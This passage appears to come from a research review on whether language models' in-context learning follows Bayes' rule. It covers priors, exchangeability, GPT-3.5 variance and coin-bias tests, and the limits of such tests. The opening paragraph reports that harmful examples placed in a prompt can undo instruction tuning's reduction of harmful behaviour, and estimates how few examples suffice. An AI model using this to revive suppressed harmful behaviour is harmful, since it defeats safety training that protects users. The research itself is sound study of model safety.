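Arora and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning mainly changes the prior. In their fits, the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B had a lower prior probability of harmful behaviour than the original, but enough harmful examples in the prompt still brought the behaviour back. For example, if training cuts the prior odds of a task by a factor of 1,000 and each example multiplies them by 4, five more examples undo the change. On GINC, however, a training method based on comparing good and bad outputs changed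 the probabilities within each task as well as the prior.

### What an unusual prior can excuse

Some apparent errors may be correct predictions about text. If people write "heads" more often than "tails" after "the coin landed on", a Bayes-optimal predictor of text should favour heads too. Written lists of coin tosses also need not be exchangeable. People who invent random sequences tend to avoid long runs, so a good predictor of such lists would use the order of the tosses. The review *Everything Is Prediction* calls sensitivity to the order of examples a direct violation of exchangeability, but it violates Bayes' rule only if the examples are exchangeable under the prior.

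No test of a model's predictions alone can show that they are not Bayesian if the prior is unrestricted. Multiplying a model's next-word probabilities gives a probability for every possible text, and the model is exactly Bayes-optimal for text drawn from that distribution. A useful test therefore has to specify how each task generates its data, even if it leaves the prior over tasks open.

Falck and colleagues narrow the possible priors by describing the data in the prompt. For a predictor that uses the description, no prior over a coin's bias can explain a systematic drift in its own continuations. In a test of GPT-3.5, the prompt described the numbers as having a variance of 1 and an unknown mean. Uncertainty about the mean can only add to the variance of a Bayesian prediction, so no prior over means can explain why the variance of the model's samples was only 0.711, with a 95% interval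 from 0.680 to 0.742. The model's predictions could have allowed for the description being wrong, but the prompt also supported the description with 100 numbers drawn from a distribution with a variance of 1.

GPT-3.5 was too certain about a coin's bias after few tosses and too uncertain after many. An unusual prior could explain either error but is unlikely to explain both, because overconfidence after few tosses would require a strong prior close to the true bias, which would also keep uncertainty low after many tosses. A prior could more easily explain the overshooting in *BayesBench*. After 75 heads in 100 tosses, a predictor that believed all coins had a bias of 0.05 or 0.95 would be right, given that prior, to predict 0.95, though it is hard to see how a model would learn such a prior from ordinary text.

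These measurements do not cover the strongest models of late 2026. Two papers from 2026, by Samanta and colleagues and by Tsvilodub and colleagues, report tests of models released in 2024, and Falck and colleagues tested even older models. Many of the tests also need a model's exact probabilities, which Gupta and colleagues note are not available for closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude.
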